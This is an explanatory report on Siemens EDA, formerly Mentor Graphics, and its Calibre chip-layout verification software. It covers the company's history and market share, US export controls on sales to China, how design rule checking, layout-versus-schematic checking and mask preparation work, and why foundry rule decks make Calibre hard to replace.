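# Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) and the chokepoint in chip-design software

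## Mentor Graphics, Siemens and the market for chip-design software

Siemens EDA makes electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design, simulate and check chips and circuit boards. It began in 1981 as Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that the German industrial group Siemens bought in 2017. It is the third-ranked EDA company, behind the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. Its best-known product is Calibre, a family of tools that check a finished chip design against the factory's rules before manufacture.

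In May 2025 the US government told all three firms to stop selling design software to China without a licence. Washington restored access that summer, but the episode did not settle whether Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm with about an eighth of the market, is a chokepoint. For export controls, a chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has few suppliers and no timely substitute, and where a government can legally order those suppliers to stop selling.

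### From code to tape-out

A flagship chip holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers design it with a sequence of programs, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026) estimate that the whole process takes 12 to 24 months for an advanced chip in *EDA Market Primer*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Engineers first write code describing what the chip should do, in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code specifies how data moves and changes at each tick of the chip's clock, but contains no shapes or positions. Engineers test it by simulating it on ordinary computers and by emulation, which means configuring special hardware to behave like the unfinished chip. This testing takes about 65 percent of the design time. Synopsys and Cadence have most of this business. Siemens also sells a simulator and an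 emulator, but has a small share of both markets.

The next step is logic synthesis, in which a program translates the code into a network of logic gates. It picks each gate from a library of ready-made cells tuned to the manufacturing process of one foundry (a company, such as TSMC, that makes chips designed by others). Synopsys dominates synthesis and Siemens is weak in it, for reasons that go back to the 1980s.

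Engineers also add circuits whose only purpose is to let test machines find defective chips after manufacture. Siemens is strong in this area. Walden Rhines, Mentor's chief executive from 1993 until the sale, credits its Tessent test tools with "a commanding market share" in a memoir on the industry site SemiWiki. Rhines is not a neutral judge, but Mentor deliberately chose to specialise in test and staffed it well.

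Placement and routing turns the network of gates into a layout, the layers of geometric shapes that define the chip for manufacture. The software positions the gates and runs billions of wires between them, over dozens of iterations that take two or three months. Synopsys and Cadence lead this step. Siemens, whose product is Aprisa, is trying to catch up.

The layout must then pass signoff, the final checks before the foundry accepts it. Some of these checks cover timing and power, where Synopsys is again strongest. Others, known as physical verification, cover the shapes themselves. Design rule checking (DRC) tests the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, such as minimum widths and spacings. There are more than 25,000 of these rules at the 3-nanometre generation. Layout versus schematic (LVS) extracts the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the circuit the engineers intended.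 Calibre performs both DRC and LVS.

The last step is tape-out, when the designers send the layout to the foundry. The foundry uses it to make masks, the patterned plates that print each layer of the chip. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs about $40 million. If the chip is faulty, a second attempt costs $50 million to $100 million and causes a delay of six to twelve months. Physical verification, which comes before tape-out, is therefore the last chance to fix a mistake cheaply.

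Kundojjala and colleagues estimate the leading tools' shares as follows; they give no figures for placement and routing.

| Step | Leading tools | Siemens's product |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS 45–50%, Cadence Xcelium 40–45% | Questa |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium 55–60%, Synopsys ZeBu 35–40% | Veloce |
| Logic synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler 84–85% | Minor |
| Placement and routing | Synopsys Fusion Compiler, Cadence Innovus | Aprisa |
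| Timing signoff | Synopsys PrimeTime over 90% | Minor |
| Physical verification | Siemens Calibre over 85% | Calibre |

They trace much of the vendors' hold on customers to the order of the steps. A team that changes its synthesis tool has to redo placement, routing, signoff and physical verification. This is a good argument about Synopsys, but it explains little about Calibre, which has nothing after it except tape-out and accounts for only about 5 percent of design time. Calibre's position depends more on the foundries. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC, Samsung and Intel all specify a layout that Calibre has passed. (Rhines concedes that some foundries accept alternatives, "grudgingly".)

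### How Mentor fell from first place to third

Mentor's three founders, Tom Bruggere, Gerry Langeler and David Moffenbeier, all came from Tektronix, an Oregon maker of electronic instruments. Bruggere managed a group there that wrote applications for a new desktop computer. Tektronix was trying to design the computer's microprocessor, operating system and applications all at once, and the project collapsed in 1980. The founders recall in *Mentor Graphics Oral History Panel Session* (Moffenbeier, Langeler and Bruggere, 2013) that the failure taught them to write the software and let somebody else build the computer.

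Mentor ran its software on workstations from Apollo Computer, another startup, after one of Mentor's first engineers saw the machine at a sales presentation. Mentor's backers had also invested in Apollo, which may have made them more willing to let one startup depend on another. Mentor's two main rivals, Daisy and Valid, built their own hardware. Mentor's choice worked very well for most of a decade, and by the late 1980s the company was the largest EDA vendor, with revenue of $380 million in 1989.

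Mentor's customers in those years were largely military, aerospace and automotive companies, which designed whole systems and wanted the same tools across all their teams. Chip makers had different needs. Texas Instruments, where Rhines then worked, ran more than 900 Apollo workstations at the peak, but it kept asking to modify Mentor's software for its own purposes, and the two companies parted ways. Langeler came to think that Mentor should have chosen depth over breadth. Mentor saw synthesis as "a nice little product line" and entered late, when Synopsys was already well ahead. It also discussed buying ECAD, which made design rule checking software, and Gateway, which made a simulator. It bought neither, and both became part of Cadence.

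Mentor's bet on Apollo went bad when customers began switching to Sun Microsystems workstations. Mentor's programs relied so heavily on Apollo's operating system that porting them looked extremely hard, and by 1989 the company had decided to rewrite them all, with a new user interface and a new underlying database. Managers expected the rewrite, Version 8.0, to take 18 months to two years. Bruggere says it took a couple of years longer than planned. (Langeler remembers shipping it in 1991, Bruggere in 1992.) It was slow and full of bugs on release. Customers who knew it was coming had put off buying, and Rhines thinks the critical mistake was discontinuing the old products before the new ones were ready. Revenue fell from about $450 million to $325 million in 1993, although part of the drop came from Mentor's decision to stop reselling hardware. Cadence overtook Mentor during the 1990s, and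 Mentor never regained first place.

Moffenbeier and colleagues don't settle whether Mentor could have avoided this by simply moving the old software to Sun. Bruggere and Langeler believe there was an easier path, while their engineers insisted that there wasn't. Kundojjala and colleagues' broader claim that no startup can replicate an EDA platform by writing one from nothing seems too strong. Mentor had to keep every customer's old designs and libraries working, and it cut off its own income while it rebuilt. A newcomer has neither problem, though it has others, such as persuading foundries to support it. Version 8.0 does suggest that even the market leader, with hundreds of engineers and a decade of experience, could misjudge the time needed by years. Anyone forecasting when a substitute for today's tools will arrive should probably allow for the same error.

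Rhines took over in late 1993 and stopped trying to match Cadence and Synopsys everywhere. Mentor concentrated on areas where it could be first: physical verification, test, circuit boards, and automotive wiring. By Rhines's account, it came to lead 13 of the 40 largest segments of the EDA market. This strategy is why it is dominant at the last step of chip design but weak in the middle.

### The sale to Siemens

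Cadence made a hostile bid for Mentor in June 2008 but withdrew it in August because it could not raise the money. If the bid had succeeded, there would probably be two large vendors today instead of three, both American. The investor Carl Icahn offered about $1.86 billion for Mentor in February 2011. Mentor stayed independent, but Icahn won three seats on its board that year and kept a stake until April 2016. Five months later, according to Fortune's *Siemens Has Agreed to Buy This Chip Design Software Company* (2016), the hedge fund Elliott Management disclosed an 8.1 percent stake and called the shares deeply undervalued.

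Siemens announced its purchase of Mentor on 14 November 2016. The price of $37.25 a share in cash was 21 percent above the last closing price and valued the company at $4.5 billion. Elliott backed the deal, which closed in March 2017. At the time Mentor had more than 5,700 employees and annual revenue of about $1.2 billion.

Siemens already sold software for designing mechanical products and planning factories. A product such as a self-driving car combines mechanical parts, electronics and embedded code, and Siemens wanted customers to be able to model all of these together in a "digital twin". It expected the deal to add more than €100 million to yearly operating profit within four years. The merger announcement from Mentor Graphics (2016) makes this case at length but never mentions Calibre, so Siemens seems to have bought its strongest position in the chip industry as part of a plan for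 cars and machinery.

Siemens kept Mentor's headquarters in Wilsonville, Oregon, and ran the company as a separate subsidiary until January 2021, when it renamed the business Siemens EDA. Because the business is based in Oregon, the US government can still give it orders under American law, even though its parent is German.

Siemens does not report EDA revenue separately. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate the unit's 2025 revenue at $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, roughly double Mentor's at the time of the sale. That is about 3 percent of the group's revenue, which was €83.4 billion in the year to September 2026 according to e-works' *西门子2026财年业绩*, a Chinese text of the annual results. The software business that includes EDA brought in €7.2 billion, up 13 percent on a comparable basis.

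The most recent figure for EDA alone comes from *Record Third Quarter* (Busch and Bienert, 2026), which reported that EDA revenue rose by more than 30 percent in April to June 2026 compared with a year earlier, while EDA orders were softer. That growth rate would not be the right one to project forward, because the comparison quarter included the weeks when the US restrictions were in force, which may have depressed revenue, and because large multi-year contracts make the figures volatile. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, for example, software orders hit a record of more than €2.5 billion, which Ralf Thomas, then Siemens's finance chief, attributed partly to several large contracts in EDA and product-management software. Siemens is still buying companies in this area, and on 10 November 2026 it announced an agreement to acquire Lauterbach, which makes tools for tracing faults in embedded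 software and complex chips (Siemens, 2026).

### Market shares

TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) gives Synopsys 31 percent of the world EDA market in 2024, Cadence 30 percent and Siemens 13 percent. Their combined 74 percent is close to the roughly 75 percent that Rhines says the three firms held for twenty years. In May 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues put their combined share at over 85 percent.

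The jump comes mostly from a change in what counts as EDA. The later estimate divides combined revenue of around $16 billion by an industry total of $18 billion, and it includes reusable circuit designs, emulation hardware and the simulation company Ansys, which Synopsys bought in July 2025. Dividing each firm's revenue by that total gives Cadence about 29 percent and Siemens 12 to 14 percent, almost exactly TrendForce's figures, while Synopsys rises from 31 percent to about 44. There is therefore little sign that Siemens's market share has changed.

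Figures for China are less complete and cover one firm at a time. Synopsys had revenue of $989.5 million there in fiscal 2024, 16 percent of its total, and Cadence had $550 million, or 12 percent. TrendForce cites an estimate from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Siemens's Calibre has over 70 percent of its market in China and that more than 90 percent of chip designers there use it. Both numbers could be true if many designers also use a second tool. The method behind them is unclear, but they are consistent enough with the worldwide estimate of over 85 percent that Calibre's lead in China isn't in serious doubt.

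### Market power and government leverage

EDA vendors with a large market share have power over their customers, and this shows in their prices. Kundojjala and colleagues find that more than 95 percent of customers stay each year, that contracts include annual price increases of 3 to 7 percent, and that an agreement worth $10 million a year in 2020 renewed at $12 million to $14 million in 2025 with no additional engineers. Customers do have some leverage, since those who threaten to evaluate a competitor's tools are typically offered 15 to 25 percent off. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, has also published the view that customers aren't dissatisfied enough with the established tools to give startups an opening.

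Government leverage differs from market power and can exist where market power is slight. Three vendors might compete fiercely on price and still all have to obey the same export order. Conversely, a monopolist outside a government's jurisdiction gives that government no leverage. A vendor uses its market power to keep customers paying, whereas an export order makes it turn them away. Using the leverage therefore tends to weaken the market power it depends on. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22 percent in fiscal 2025, and its management said that the companies it could not sell to were looking for alternatives, typically local ones.

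What counts as "timely" in the definition of a chokepoint depends on whether it is applied to one company or to the whole industry. A Chinese tool that is ready in five years would not help a company planning to tape out next spring, but it could end the chokepoint for the industry. Licensing terms also shorten the time a customer has. Under the old perpetual licences, a customer could stop paying and keep using the version it had. Most EDA revenue now comes from time-limited licences, and a customer loses the tool when its licence lapses.

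Whether Washington can restrict Siemens EDA's sales matters more at some steps of chip design than at others. In synthesis or placement and routing, Siemens matters mainly as an alternative supplier. If Washington could stop only Synopsys and Cadence, a Chinese designer could still use Siemens's weaker tools. In physical verification, Siemens sells the leading product, which would stay on sale if an order bound only the two American firms.

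## How Calibre checks a chip layout

Chip designers run Calibre to check a layout before tape-out, and foundries run it to prepare masks. Both jobs are mostly geometry. A layout file lists each polygon's corner coordinates and layer. It doesn't label polygons as wires or parts of transistors, so the software has to work this out from how they overlap.

### Design rule checking

A DRC run starts from two files: the layout and the rule deck, which contains the foundry's coded rules for one manufacturing process. Many rules concern structures that span several layers. A transistor's gate, for example, is where a strip of polysilicon crosses active silicon. The tool therefore begins by deriving new layers. Intersecting the polysilicon layer with the active layer gives a layer of gates, and subtracting the gates from the active layer leaves the sources and drains, the two ends of a transistor's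 current path.

The tool then measures distances between edges. *OpenDRC* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) explains that a minimum width reflects the finest line the foundry can print, and a minimum spacing keeps neighbouring wires electrically separate. A minimum enclosure is the margin by which one shape must surround another, in case the layers don't line up perfectly. Comparing every edge with every other would take far too long, so OpenDRC, an open-source checker, draws a box around each polygon, enlarges it by the distance in the rule, and compares edges only where boxes overlap.

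Suppose a rule requires 20 nanometres between metal wires (the numbers here are illustrative). One wire runs from 0 to 20 nanometres and the next from 36 to 56. The gap is 16 nanometres, so the tool reports a violation and its location. An equivalent method is to grow each wire by half the required spacing and look for overlaps. The first wire now ends at 30 and the second starts at 26, so they overlap by 4 nanometres, which is how much further apart the wires need to be. If the designer moves the second wire 4 nanometres away from the first, the grown shapes touch without overlapping and the layout passes.

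Rules used to be about this simple. *Computer Aids for VLSI Design* (Rubin, 1994) gives 6 microns as both the minimum width and the minimum spacing of metal wires in some older processes. In advanced processes, the required spacing often depends on what is nearby. For example, the foundry might require 30 nanometres next to any wire wider than 60 nanometres. If the designer then widens the first wire to 80 nanometres on the side away from its neighbour, the layout fails even though the gap is still 20 nanometres.

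Some rules don't concern distances. John Ferguson, a product manager at Siemens EDA, describes several in *6 frequent design rule checking errors every IC designer should know* (2025). Foundries polish each layer flat, and an uneven spread of metal makes the polishing uneven, so the tool measures how much metal each window of the layout contains. A long wire can also collect charge during manufacturing and destroy the thin insulation of the gate it connects to. To prevent this, the tool compares the area of the metal with the area of the gate, so it must trace connections as well as measure shapes.

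It's unclear how many rules a modern deck holds. Ferguson refers to "millions of checks" in *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment* (2025), but to thousands of rules in *The IC designers complete guide to design rule checking*, which Siemens published the same month. The larger number might count every individual operation. The trade magazine Electronic Design gives a figure of tens of thousands, which fits better with Kundojjala and colleagues' estimate of more than 25,000. Ferguson says checking a full chip takes many hours or even days, and the largest jobs run on more than 1,000 processors.

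### Layout versus schematic

A layout can pass every geometric rule and still be the wrong circuit. For example, if two wires that should be separate overlap, the merged shape may still follow the rules. Layout-versus-schematic (LVS) checking catches this kind of mistake.

The *LVS Introduction* in the manual for KLayout, an open-source layout tool, uses an inverter as a very small example. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. This one has two transistors. The upper one, a PMOS transistor, connects the output to the supply voltage (VDD) when the input is low. The lower one, an NMOS transistor, connects the output to ground (VSS) when the input is high.

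The software first recognises the devices. A transistor forms wherever polysilicon crosses active silicon, and the surrounding layers determine its type, which is PMOS inside a region called an n-well and NMOS outside one. The software then groups shapes into nets, which are sets of shapes with an electrical path between them. Touching shapes on a conducting layer belong to the same net, and contacts extend the net to the layers above or below. The result is a graph in which nets link the terminals of devices.

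The last step is to match this graph to the intended circuit. The match depends on which terminals each net joins, so names don't have to agree. Designers often split a wide transistor into parallel strips, so KLayout can combine the strips into one device before comparing. Calibre's LVS tool has the same two phases, extraction and comparison, according to Tech Design Forum's *Improve your LVS debug productivity*.

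A correct inverter, with its wells tied to the supplies, has four nets: IN, OUT, VDD and VSS. Suppose a stray piece of metal joins the output wire to the ground wire.

| Terminal | Intended net | Net extracted from the faulty layout |
|---|---|---|
| PMOS gate | IN | IN |
| PMOS source | VDD | VDD |
| PMOS drain | OUT | OUT and VSS merged |
| NMOS gate | IN | IN |
| NMOS drain | OUT | OUT and VSS merged |
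| NMOS source | VSS | OUT and VSS merged |

The faulty layout has three nets instead of four, and both ends of its NMOS transistor connect to the same net, so no renaming can make the two graphs match. Electronic Design's *A Guide on LVS in the Nanometer Era* explains that a layout with fewer nets than the schematic is the usual sign of a short in a Calibre report. If the wires carry text labels, Calibre can catch the short before the comparison, because a single net has two names.

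Detecting a short is much easier than locating it. Power and ground nets stretch across the whole chip, so the polygon causing the short could be almost anywhere. Calibre lets an engineer mark a suspect polygon and repeat the connection check as if that polygon weren't there, without altering the layout. If the short disappears, the engineer has found the cause. Walia reports in *Enhanced short isolation process for faster circuit verification* that designs at 5 nanometres can contain over 15,000 shorts, though that presumably describes an early layout, not one close to tape-out.

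LVS can't detect an error in the layout if its reference circuit contains the same error. Electronic Design gives the example of an engineer who accidentally deletes a component from the design database and then exports the reference circuit from that same database. The layout and the reference both lack the component, so they match, and the tool reports the layout as correct.

### Checking a repeated cell once

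Software can check chips with billions of transistors partly because the chips are so repetitive. Designers build them from cells, and one memory cell may appear a million times or more. The layout file stores the cell's shapes once and records each further use as a pointer and a position. A flat checker expands every pointer first, so a cell with 20 shapes and a million copies becomes 20 million shapes. A hierarchical checker examines the 20 shapes once, then checks how the copies interact with their surroundings.

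The second part is necessary because two cells that are each legal alone can break a rule when placed side by side. If one cell has a wire 6 nanometres inside its right edge and its neighbour has a wire 8 nanometres inside its left edge, the wires are 14 nanometres apart, which breaks the 20-nanometre rule from the earlier example.

Mentor solved this with selective promotion, a technique that Rhines, in his memoir on SemiWiki, credits to Mentor engineer Laurence Grodd. Grodd's patent application, *Placement based design cells injection into an integrated circuit design* (2002), describes how it works. The tool checks part of a cell within the cell itself if the result is the same wherever the cell sits. It promotes the rest, which depends on the surroundings, to the larger cell that contains it. That larger cell includes the neighbours, so the tool can resolve most of what it promoted. Anything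 that still depends on the outside goes up another level.

Tools can also create intermediate cells to reduce promotion. Grodd's example is a square array of 16 identical cells. The tool pairs neighbouring cells, joins two pairs into a row of four, joins two rows into a block of eight, and builds the array from two blocks. Flat checking would cover all 16 cells and the 24 borders between them. The regrouped version needs one cell check and four seam checks, one for each doubling. In the ideal case, an array of about a million cells would need only 20 seam checks. Grodd's own invention was a way to choose where to divide less regular designs.

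The gain from hierarchical checking varies a lot with the design. KLayout's developer found hierarchical methods very effective for memory, but of little help on large routing layers or in density calculations, which depend on wide areas of the chip. The developer preferred to check a flat layout in tiles, partly because of patent claims on the hierarchical methods, although KLayout now has a hierarchical mode too. Ferguson's statement that flattening a modern chip would be "computationally impossible" therefore seems a little strong, but hierarchical methods do save an enormous amount of computation on repetitive designs.

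Hierarchy also makes the results easier to read. An error inside a cell with a million copies is one mistake, but a flat checker reports it a million times. *Exploiting Structure in Integrated Circuit Design Analysis*, an early argument for the approach, points out that engineers often miss a real error because it is buried under repeated messages about a few others.

The advantage of hierarchical checking became decisive at the 350-nanometre generation in the 1990s, when, as Cadence puts it, flat checking "ran out of steam". Transistor counts have since risen by a factor of thousands. To be usable on large chips, a new checker has to handle hierarchy well without changing the results, which is probably harder than implementing the rules one by one.

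### How double patterning complicates the rules

For many years the best production machines printed chips with 193-nanometre light. By the 20-nanometre generation, the lines on some layers were too close together to print in one exposure. Foundries began splitting each such layer between two masks and exposing the wafer twice, so that the shapes on each mask were further apart. This technique, called double patterning, requires a check that can't be done by measuring gaps.

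Michael White, then a marketing director for Calibre at Mentor, describes the method in *A Look Behind the Mask of Multi-Patterning*. The tool turns the layer into a graph, with a node for each polygon and a link between any two polygons that are too close to share a mask. It then two-colours the graph, assigning the first polygon to one mask, its neighbours to the other, and so on along the links.

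Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that shapes on the same mask must be 40 nanometres apart, and that shapes A, B and C are each 25 nanometres from the other two. Every gap is wide enough for the finished layer. But if A goes on the first mask and B on the second, C is too close to one of them on either mask. Four shapes in a ring, each too close only to its two neighbours, can be split between the two masks by alternating around the ring. Any ring with an odd number of shapes makes the split impossible.

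These errors can involve many polygons. A designer can fix an error by widening any one gap in the ring to 40 nanometres, but moving a polygon away from one neighbour may push it towards another and create a new odd ring. Calibre tries to warn designers of this before they make the change. Designers can let the foundry choose the masks, but they still have to deliver a layout for which a legal choice exists.

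Finding a two-colouring is quick even for a huge graph. With three masks, the software has two options at each step instead of one, and may have to backtrack. White notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. To exclude the difficult cases, foundries and EDA vendors agreed on extra layout rules for advanced processes, beyond those needed for manufacturing.

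Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, reduced the need for multiple masks. It also brought random printing defects and new mask rules, according to Ferguson. Some shapes pass all the numerical rules but still print badly, so foundries supply libraries of known bad patterns for the tool to search for.

### Preparing the masks

After tape-out, foundries also use Calibre for optical proximity correction (OPC), which distorts the mask to compensate for printing errors. A mask that copied the layout exactly would print the wrong shapes, because light spreads when it passes through such small openings. Corners would come out rounded, lines would end too early, and the width of a line would depend on how close its neighbours are.

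The software cuts the edges of each polygon into short segments and simulates what the mask would print. It measures the distance between each printed edge and its target, moves the segments, and runs the simulation again. If a line prints 10 nanometres short, for example, the software might lengthen the mask shape by 10 nanometres, find that the line is still 4 nanometres short, and lengthen it further. It repeats this until the errors are within tolerance. Another method, inverse lithography, takes more computation. It starts from the desired print and calculates a mask that would produce it, often with curved shapes that look little like the original layout.

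OPC needs no work from the chip's designers, as White notes, so most of them never deal with this side of Calibre. It still matters for export controls, because a foundry that lost access to the software could have trouble making masks even for customers whose layouts had already passed every check.

### AI around the checking engine

Calibre's checking engine is deterministic, so the same layout and rule deck should always produce the same violations. Siemens has mostly added AI around this engine, to help engineers deal with the output. Engineers need this help most early in a project, when designers assemble a full chip from unfinished blocks and a single run can produce billions of errors.

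Siemens presented Calibre Vision AI, a tool that groups layout errors, at the Design Automation Conference in 2025. *Calibre Vision AI at #62DAC* (Payne, 2025) reports from the company's talk that the tool sorted 600 million errors from 3,400 checks into 381 groups in one run. It uses unsupervised learning, which finds clusters without labelled examples, to group errors by location and proximity. For instance, a misplaced block may break dozens of rules in thousands of places, and an engineer can fix all of these errors by moving the block.

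The comparison with 600 million overstates the result, because sorting the errors by rule would already give 3,400 piles. The fairer figure is a ninefold reduction. That would still save a lot of work if each group had one cause, but the number of groups doesn't show whether it did. Siemens also said that early users halved their rounds of debugging, and that 790 million errors loaded in 45 seconds instead of 15 minutes. The faster loading came with a more compact file format, so it isn't evidence about the AI. As of that talk, a human still had to fix the violations.

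A related product, Calibre nmDRC Recon, uses AI heuristics to choose which rules to run on an early layout. It favours rules that involve only a small area and finishes in minutes. Skipping the other rules could leave some errors undetected at first, but the full rule deck still runs at signoff.

Researchers have also trained models to predict violations instead of checking for them exactly. A paper by He and colleagues cites speed-ups of tens of times, but with lower accuracy. That trade makes sense while a layout is still changing, but much less at signoff. A checker that misjudged one location in a million would get a thousand wrong on a chip with a billion locations, and one missed error could ruin a set of masks.

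AI is more deeply involved in the computation for mask preparation. *How AI is transforming IC signoff and manufacturing*, an August 2026 Siemens white paper by Rey, who runs Siemens EDA, says that neural networks help model the printing process and cut OPC run times by two-thirds or more. It also claims speed-ups of hundreds of times for inverse lithography. The paper doesn't describe the tests behind these numbers, so they are best read as what the company considers achievable. Approximation is less dangerous here than in DRC because the foundry can simulate the finished mask and correct the model's errors.

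A Chinese chip designer would debug more slowly without the AI aids, but without the engine it would have to find another way to show the foundry that its layout is fit to manufacture.

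## Why Calibre is hard to replace

Even a rival checker that measures every distance on a chip correctly can't be used for signoff without a rule deck that the foundry accepts. Each vendor's tool has its own deck language, so a foundry that wants to support three checkers must write, test and update three decks.

### How a rule deck makes a standard

The foundry first writes its rules in a manual, then codes them as a deck for a particular checking tool. It tests the deck on layouts with known errors and revises it as test wafers reveal new problems. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, foundries start developing design kits, which include the decks, with EDA vendors about 24 months before production. The first designers on a new process have to use whichever checker has a finished deck. Most of them already own Calibre, so the foundry has good reason to write that deck first, which gives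 the next designers good reason to buy Calibre.

Coding the rules also leaves room for disagreement about unusual shapes. According to Siemens's product text, which appears in Environmental Expert's *Calibre nmDRC Platform Software*, all major foundries have used Calibre as their internal signoff checker for over 25 years. If so, the way Calibre applies an ambiguous rule is in practice the foundry's interpretation. A competing tool that applies the rule differently will look wrong even if its interpretation is more sensible.

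Decks can tie people to Calibre even on a process that no factory runs. ASAP7 is a model of a 7-nanometre process that universities use for research. Its certified LVS deck needs a 2018 version of Calibre that few academic groups can still get. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026), which used ASAP7's rules to test how well AI agents repair layouts, therefore scored the agents on DRC alone, with KLayout. The researchers only afterwards wrote their own checker to confirm that the repairs hadn't changed the circuit.

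### From Dracula to Calibre

Calibre exists because Mentor lost the right to resell Dracula, ECAD's design rule checker, when Cadence bought ECAD and ended the agreement. Mentor then licensed a checker that Texas Instruments had developed for its own chips, and sold it as Checkmate. Rhines, who was still at Texas Instruments, signed the contract on that company's behalf. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Walden (Wally) C. Rhines* (2012), he recalls that Mentor's share of the market for design rule checkers was small compared with Dracula's.

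Texas Instruments didn't want to extend the arrangement to another generation of the software, so Mentor bought out its rights and started on a new checker in January 1994. Grodd led the work on design rules, and Koby Kresh led the work on LVS. Grodd had kept a database of designs that customers had verified with Checkmate. Rhines says this helped the new tool handle hundreds of variations in design style. Mentor launched Calibre in late 1996.

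Mentor nearly kept Calibre from most of the market. It sold a layout editor that competed with Cadence's Virtuoso, and Calibre was a superior checker that gave customers a reason to buy that editor. Selling Calibre separately would have helped Virtuoso's users. Then somebody slipped a copy to AMD, whose designers liked it, and Mentor decided to show Calibre at the industry's annual conference. This upset Intel, which had become a major customer for the older Checkmate line and was expecting a different roadmap.

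The foundries adopted Calibre next. Mentor's sales force had put few people on TSMC and its Taiwanese competitor UMC because it knew they wouldn't pay much for tools. Without permission, Brian Derrick, who ran the physical verification division, hired his own specialists to support Danny Perng, a salesman in Taiwan who wanted to pursue the foundries. They won over TSMC's engineers, and later UMC's. Each foundry was probably worth more to Mentor than its licence fees, because its adoption of Calibre gave its customers a reason to adopt it too. In the 2012 interview, Rhines said Calibre brought in 25 to 30 percent of Mentor's revenue.

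### Quality or lock-in

The competing explanation for Calibre's lead is that it remains the best checker at each new process. Santarini gives both explanations in a 2017 company blog post, *Calibre Evolves Constantly*. He concedes that foundries tend to write decks for Calibre before they write them for competing tools, which gives it an advantage, but argues that Mentor's engineers have to re-earn that advantage because they "essentially reinvent the tool" for every new process.

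Calibre's early history supports the quality explanation. It displaced Dracula, which had the customers and presumably the rule decks, at a time when flat checking could no longer handle the largest chips. But good technology wasn't enough. Rhines says Mentor filed no patents on its early methods (Grodd's application came later), and that ISS, a small company that Avanti eventually bought, adopted many of them, including hierarchical checking. Even so, *EDA leaders trade places* (Goering, 2001) reports a Gartner Dataquest survey in which Mentor widened its lead in design rule checking during 2000, mostly at Avanti's expense.

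A later episode is harder to interpret. DeepChip's *Mentor Calibre DRC/LVS* (2006) describes a survey that asked chip designers which checker they expected to use in future. Magma's Mojave got 76 percent and Calibre 8 percent, with some people naming more than one, but the expected switch did not happen. Many users were apparently ready to leave Calibre, which is evidence against the idea that they stayed because they were satisfied. However, Mojave may also have disappointed them once they tried it.

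Outsiders can't easily compare the tools, because the industry has no independent public benchmarks. *Present and Future of the EDA Oligopoly* (Frazzoli, 2023) reports that vendors and analysts said such benchmarks would be of little use because every customer's designs are different, though the vendors have an obvious interest in saying so. Rhines told Frazzoli that engineers consider an alternative when their existing tools can't handle a new design, and that management's attempts to impose a change rarely work.

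Most plausibly, Calibre won its position through quality and the decks now protect it, provided Siemens keeps the tool good enough for each new process. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Siemens EDA spends 25 to 28 percent of revenue on research and development, against 34 percent at Synopsys and 30 percent at Cadence. They attribute the lower figure to how little Siemens needs to do to defend Calibre. This is weak evidence because the figure covers all of Siemens EDA, not just Calibre. If this explanation is right, a rival tool that only matches Calibre will struggle unless an export order cuts off access to Calibre.

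### A small market with a required product

The best outside estimate of Calibre's share with a known date is for 2016. The research firm Gary Smith EDA put Mentor at 72 percent of design rule checking, Cadence at 17 percent and Synopsys at 10 percent, figures reproduced in *Calibre DRC, LVS and DFM overview*, a set of Mentor slides (Niehoff, 2019). Kundojjala and colleagues' figure of over 85 percent doesn't necessarily mean that Calibre has gained ground, because its basis isn't public and it covers only 7 nanometres and below, while the 2016 estimates cover all processes. Niehoff also says that customers were using Calibre for 49 of the 50 or so chips due to tape out on TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2018. That figure comes from a vendor's sales presentation, but it fits the pattern of a stronger lead on newer processes.

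Siemens EDA can control a step that nearly every advanced chip must pass, despite having only 13 percent of EDA revenue, because the step accounts for a small share of EDA spending. If Calibre still brings in 25 to 30 percent of the unit's revenue, it earns roughly $550 million to $750 million a year, or 3 to 4 percent of an $18 billion industry. At a market share of 85 percent, all the world's spending on physical verification would come to only 4 to 5 percent of spending on EDA. Revenue share doesn't measure how much designers depend on the step, since they can't tape out without completing it, whatever it costs.

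### Current certifications

Calibre has foundry approval for the newest processes at TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the three companies that offer leading-edge manufacturing to outside customers. Siemens announced TSMC's approval in April 2026 (Siemens, 2026) and Samsung's in a 2025 release and a May 2026 update (Siemens, 2025, 2026). Intel's certifications followed on 27 July (Siemens, 2026). TSMC's A16 and A14 processes and Intel's 18A-P and 14A are named after angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre.

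| Foundry | Processes with Calibre approval | Advanced packaging |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 3 nm, 2 nm, A16, A14 | Checks for 3DFabric stacks |
| Samsung | 14 nm to 2 nm; next 2 nm version in progress | Checks for the Cube-E test package |
| Intel | 18A-P, 14A | Design and verification workflow for EMIB |

Packaging matters because large AI processors now combine several chips in one package. A chip that is correct on its own can still fail if its contacts don't line up with its neighbour's. Calibre 3DStack checks the alignment and connections between chips, and checks the interposer, the layer of wiring that joins them, against design rules. Samsung's test package has more than two million pins, too many to check by eye.

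Chip companies seldom say which checker they used to sign off a particular product, so the evidence about AI chips is mostly indirect. The leading AI processors are made on TSMC's advanced processes, and according to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC specifies a layout that Calibre has passed. Probably few of these chips skipped Calibre. The inference is weaker for Samsung, whose recent work includes Nvidia's Groq 3 and Tesla's AI5. Futurum Group's *Samsung's 2nm Advance Draws on EDA Innovation from Cadence, Siemens, and Synopsys* reports that all three vendors announced certified design flows for Samsung's 2-nanometre processes at the same event in 2026.

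### The American alternatives

Synopsys sells a checker called IC Validator, and Cadence sells one called Pegasus. Foundries supply rule decks for both, and the two products are by far the closest substitutes for Calibre.

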